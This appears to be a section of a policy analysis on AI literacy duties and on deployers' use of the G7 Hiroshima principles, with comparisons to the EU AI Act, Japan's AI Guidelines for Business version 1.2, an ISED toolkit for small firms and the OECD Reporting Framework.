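| Which systems | Advanced AI systems | AI systems in general |
| Whose literacy | Their own and, where appropriate, that of others | That of staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf |
| What they should do | Seek opportunities to improve it | Take measures to support its development, taking account of people's knowledge and the setting |
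| Level to reach | None set | No specific level for any individual |
| Sharing information about risks | Encouraged | Not covered |
| Enforcement | None | National authorities, with penalties under national law |

The amendment brought the two texts closer together, since both now require effort rather than a result. EU legislators said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms. The experiments give this some support, since short training may raise skill by only a few points and an employer can hardly guarantee a set level. But a duty of effort is also easier to meet with a token course. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German AI education platform AI Campus, welcomed the change as a pragmatic adjustment that kept the duty in place.

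The duty in Article 4 applies to the hospital even if GPT-4o, the model behind its letter program, is no longer among the most advanced. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers published before the amendment, advised that asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough. If employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements, for example, their company should tell them about risks such as hallucination, when a model makes things up. Organisations can keep an internal record of training and do not need a certificate.

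The main remaining difference is enforcement, though the EU duty is weaker than it appears. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the AI Act sets no fine for breaching Article 4, and found it strange to create an obligation without one. The European Union's *Chapter XII Penalties* still does not list Article 4 among the breaches with EU-wide maximum fines. However, the Commission thought national authorities could impose penalties under national law, and that this would be more likely if poor training had led to an incident. The July 2026 amendment supports that view, since member states must now set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, and the text expressly allows administrative fines.

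Each member state also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A private hospital that trains nobody could therefore face a fine in a country where a public hospital would receive only a warning.

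## How the principles have been used since 2023

Japan's government has cited the December principles and addressed them to deployers. Elsewhere, governments and organisations have mostly worked with the October principles and the Code of Conduct, even when writing for deployers. Eleven principles are the same in the October and December texts, so a company that tests its AI systems or protects personal data could be following either. Better evidence that the December text matters would be a government or company citing it by name, using it to guide deployers, or acting on its twelfth principle.

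### Japan's guidelines for business

Japan's communications and economy ministries issued their AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, merging three older sets of Japanese guidelines. The guidelines are voluntary. In the current version, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), the ministries divide businesses into three roles:

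- An *AI developer* develops AI systems, which includes collecting data, training models and adjusting them after release.
- An *AI provider* builds AI into an application, product or business process and supplies it to others.
- An *AI business user* uses an AI system or service in its business.

Public bodies count as businesses. Japan has no separate role for deployers, so the hospital in the discharge letter example is a business user both when it installs the program and when it relies on the letters.

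The guidelines do not apply to private users, whom the ministries call "non-business users". This group includes people who use AI outside work and people who benefit or suffer from a business's use of it, such as the patient whose letter omits a diagnosis. Businesses should protect them from unexpected harm, but the ministries set no tasks for them and refer consumers to a separate handbook. The guidelines are therefore narrower than the December principles, which seem to include private users.

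The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry set out ten guidelines common to all three roles. The eighth, on education and literacy, is the closest to the twelfth G7 principle and is more demanding. Under it, businesses should make sure that staff who work with AI know enough for that work, whereas the G7 ministers set no level. Businesses should also consider retraining staff as AI takes over tasks, offer education that suits different generations and, where necessary, educate customers and others. According to their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), the ministries drew the ten guidelines from older Japanese texts and from those of the OECD, UNESCO, the EU, the United States and the G7. It is hard to tell how much, if any, of the eighth guideline came from the twelfth principle.

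The ministries' guidance for business users also covers the doctor's main job in the example, which is deciding whether to rely on the AI system's output. None of the headings in the December principles mentions this. The ministries say business users should understand how accurate the output is before relying on it, and take responsibility for the decision to use it. People who approve the system's judgements should first think through their own reasons for agreeing, so that they don't trust it too much.

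### What changed in version 1.2

*AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025), the previous version of the guidelines from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, adapts all twelve December principles for businesses involved in advanced AI systems. The Japanese text dates from March 2025. It adds short explanations under the headlines, many of them from the October text, which restore some of the guidance that the G7 ministers left out in December.

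In version 1.2, of 31 March 2026, the ministries reproduced the G7 text itself and changed the sentence that introduces it.

| | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which businesses | Those involved in advanced AI systems | Those involved in AI systems, advanced or not |
| What they should do | "Comply" with the principles | Act in line with them |
| Wording of the principles | Adapted for businesses | The G7's own |
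| Explanations under the first eleven | Short, many from the October text | Apparently none |
| Twelfth principle, on literacy | Provide opportunities to improve it | Seek opportunities to improve it |

The wider scope would be a significant change, but the English translation is provisional and oddly worded. Its phrase "business operators involved in all AI systems" literally means businesses involved in every AI system. In the Japanese outline, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), the phrase can mean either "businesses involved in any AI system" or "all businesses involved in AI systems", and neither reading is limited to advanced AI.

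The full Japanese text, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026), confirms that this was an edit and not a translator's mistake. The ministries marked up their changes from version 1.1, so deleted and new words run together in this copy. Comparing it with the clean outline shows that they replaced 高度な ("advanced") with 全ての ("all") and softened the verb from 遵守 ("comply") to 即した行動 ("act in line with"). The explanations from version 1.1 still follow the G7 text in the marked-up copy, but they were probably deleted, because the outline contains only the G7 text.

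The extent of the wider scope is still unclear. A chart in the Japanese outline lists the G7 principles under measures for advanced AI systems, and the principles are mostly about such systems. According to the introductory sentence, a clinic that uses a simple program to schedule appointments should now act in line with them. But the clinic would have to work out for itself what they mean for an ordinary system.

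The change does help with older models such as GPT-4o, which would be harder to exclude from version 1.2 than from the G7 principles. But version 1.2 gives a hospital less explanation of the principles than version 1.1 did, so the hospital would need to rely more on the rest of the guidelines.

### A toolkit for deployers without the December principles

ISED's toolkit for small firms that use AI sets out advice from an online G7 workshop held on 24 July 2025. More than 260 people from 26 countries took part in the workshop and a follow-up survey. The toolkit is mainly for deployers with fewer than 250 employees, but it names only the October principles, which it reprints at the end.

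Participants most often named three principles as hard for small firms to apply. ISED did not report how many people chose each one, and the participants included governments, charities and academics as well as businesses. The advice for each was as follows:

- *Principle 1, on assessing and reducing risks.* Before using an AI system, a firm should think about what could go wrong and whether AI suits the task. For riskier tasks, it can buy from a trusted supplier that has tested the system and explains how to use it.
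- *Principle 2, on problems after deployment.* A firm should keep monitoring riskier systems. If a customer service chatbot keeps giving wrong information, for example, the firm may need to work with its developer to fix it.
- *Principle 10, on technical standards.* A firm can choose suppliers whose products meet recognised standards, and should look for chances to help write new ones.

This advice is a good example of applying the principles "in appropriate forms", as the G7 ministers put it in December 2023. A small firm cannot examine a model's training data, but it can ask whether a supplier has tested the product. Much of the advice still depends on developers and suppliers, since a firm can choose a well-tested product only if one is available.

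Using the October text helps deployers because it includes the explanations that the December text lacks. But the toolkit could have added the twelfth principle, which is relevant to two of the problems participants described. Decision-makers in small firms often did not understand how AI could help or harm their business, and firms lacked the technical expertise to put the G7's guidance into practice.

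To deal with these problems, ISED suggests resources such as lists of approved suppliers, an OECD database of AI incidents, a Canadian standard for organisations with fewer than 500 employees, and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The Japanese guidelines include the December principles, although ISED's toolkit does not mention them.

### Who reports, and on what

The Reporting Framework measures how organisations apply the Code of Conduct, not the December principles. An organisation can describe its training for staff or the public, because the Code covers both, but the framework has no separate place to report on the twelfth principle.

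The number of reports has grown slowly. After a pilot with 20 organisations in 2024, the OECD published the first reports in April 2025. CAIDP names 17 organisations in that first group, while *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article on the G7's October 2026 meeting, gives the number as 19. By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported, nine of them Japanese companies. As of 2 October 2026, 31 organisations had reported under a revised version, Reporting Framework 2.0.

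These 31 do not include all of the earlier 25. Only seven are Japanese companies, so at least two of the nine from March are missing. Those companies may have reported under the first version but not yet under the second.

Most of the organisations in the first group develop AI models or sell AI products, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two likely exceptions are Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea and the Canadian telecoms company TELUS. A school is unlikely to train advanced AI models, so Fayston probably reported mainly as a deployer, and TELUS may have done so too. If so, some deployers have used a framework meant for developers to show publicly how they manage AI.

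The framework does not seem to have a version for deployers or small firms. ISED wrote in its toolkit that the OECD was preparing resources to help small firms apply the Code of Conduct, but these would still be about the Code. Neither CAIDP nor 春夏冬 mentions a separate questionnaire for deployers.

Deployers can also benefit from reading the reports. A hospital choosing between two letter programs could compare what the companies behind the models have published about testing and security. In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier for users and others to understand. Clearer reports would help deployers choose a supplier, but would not show how deployers themselves behave.

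### The Friends Group and its training projects

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 as a voluntary group for countries that support "the spirit" of the process. The group had 66 countries and regions in March 2026 and 70 by August, counting the European Union. A separate Partners Community of companies, international bodies and other organisations grew from 38 members in March to 52 in October.

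These numbers show that the Hiroshima process is popular with governments, but not that 70 governments have adopted the December principles, since a country can support the general aims of the process without using any particular text.

In its Action Plan 2026, which it announced in Tokyo on 16 March, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) lists voluntary projects by members and partners. Several are about literacy and training:

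- The World Bank and Japan's communications ministry plan AI courses in Japan for members of the group, covering skills, infrastructure and AI in local languages.
- Japan's development agency, JICA, plans to expand an online AI education programme for developing countries that it ran in 2025.
- Microsoft offers training in AI and cybersecurity, and uses games to teach AI literacy.
- The software company Salesforce offers AI courses for all skill levels on its free learning site, which has more than six million learners.
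- A network of AI research centres in Canada, France and Japan will help to set up student communities in developing countries.

The twelfth principle encourages projects like these, which improve other people's understanding of AI. But the group does not mention the December principles in the plan. Some of the projects are existing company programmes that would probably have gone ahead anyway. Salesforce, for instance, has a commercial reason to teach people to use its products. The World Bank courses are more closely linked to the Hiroshima process because they are for the group's own members.

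Under the plan, Fayston, the South Korean school, will also compare the Reporting Framework with the rules that schools use to govern themselves and look for gaps. This could show what a deployer needs from a framework written for developers. The school planned a working paper for 2026.

### The G7's own decisions

The G7 has continued the Hiroshima process under each presidency since Japan's, but concentrated on the Code of Conduct. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers gave the OECD the job of developing tools to monitor the Code, and the leaders supported this in June.

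Under Canada's presidency in 2025, the G7 paid more attention to organisations that use AI. At their June summit in Kananaskis, the leaders launched a plan to help businesses adopt AI and said they would "leverage the outcomes" of the Hiroshima process to build trust. The toolkit that followed used the October principles, although the December ones would have been a natural fit.

The G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, under France's presidency. They praised the revised Reporting Framework and welcomed the Friends Group's action plan. They also endorsed seven principles for making the internet safer for young people, including age checks and parental controls.

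The ministers met again online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. The French chair issued a statement on AI security about frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. The ministers discussed what providers of these models could do throughout development, including before and after release, to "identify, assess and mitigate" risks. This is very close to the wording of the first Hiroshima principle, which is the same in both sets. The October 2023 set is the more likely source because the discussion was about the companies that provide the models.

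The chair's statement also listed the Reporting Framework among existing work that the G7 could use, and raised the option of a high-level group to coordinate its response to serious developments. 春夏冬, who covered both the May and October meetings, does not mention the December principles in connection with either meeting. A news article could easily omit a passing reference in the official texts, but the omission suggests that the principles were not a main topic.

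Literacy, the subject of the twelfth principle, is still on the G7's agenda, but ministers now discuss it as part of protecting young people. In October, Japan's communications minister, Fujii Hisayuki, described efforts to improve the online literacy of people of all ages, including children.

### Evidence for and against influence

Any influence the December principles have had is probably clearest in Japan. The ministries reproduced the G7 text in their guidelines instead of keeping their own adaptation, and addressed it to businesses that use ordinary AI as well as advanced AI. Officials took these guidelines into account when writing rules in May 2025 for how the national government buys and uses generative AI. A handbook for local authorities also refers to the guidelines, so a city office may act on ideas from the December text without having read it.

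The broader direction of the G7's work also fits this view. In September 2023, ministers gave priority to developers. By 2025, they were helping small firms deploy AI, and the Friends Group was soon organising training for people in developing countries. Both efforts follow from the main idea of the December text, that safety depends on everyone who works with AI. Governments often absorb an idea from soft law without citing its source.

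The argument that the principles have had little influence is stronger outside Japan. Japan held the G7 presidency when ministers wrote them, so its use of them is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone else. Even in Japan, the guidelines' most useful instructions for a hospital, on checking output and training staff, are in parts that the ministries based on many sources. Those instructions would probably be much the same if the G7 had never written a twelfth principle.

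The toolkit is the most telling example because it explains to deployers, on behalf of the G7, how to apply the Hiroshima principles. If the December text had become the standard reference for deployers, the toolkit would almost certainly have used it. A simpler explanation for the growing interest in deployers is that far more organisations use AI now than in 2023.

The lack of recorded use results partly from how the G7 designed the process. For example, a hospital that trained its staff because of the twelfth principle would have nowhere to report it. Some use of the December principles has therefore probably gone unnoticed, but there is little reason to think it is widespread, because even the G7's own advice for deployers leaves them out.
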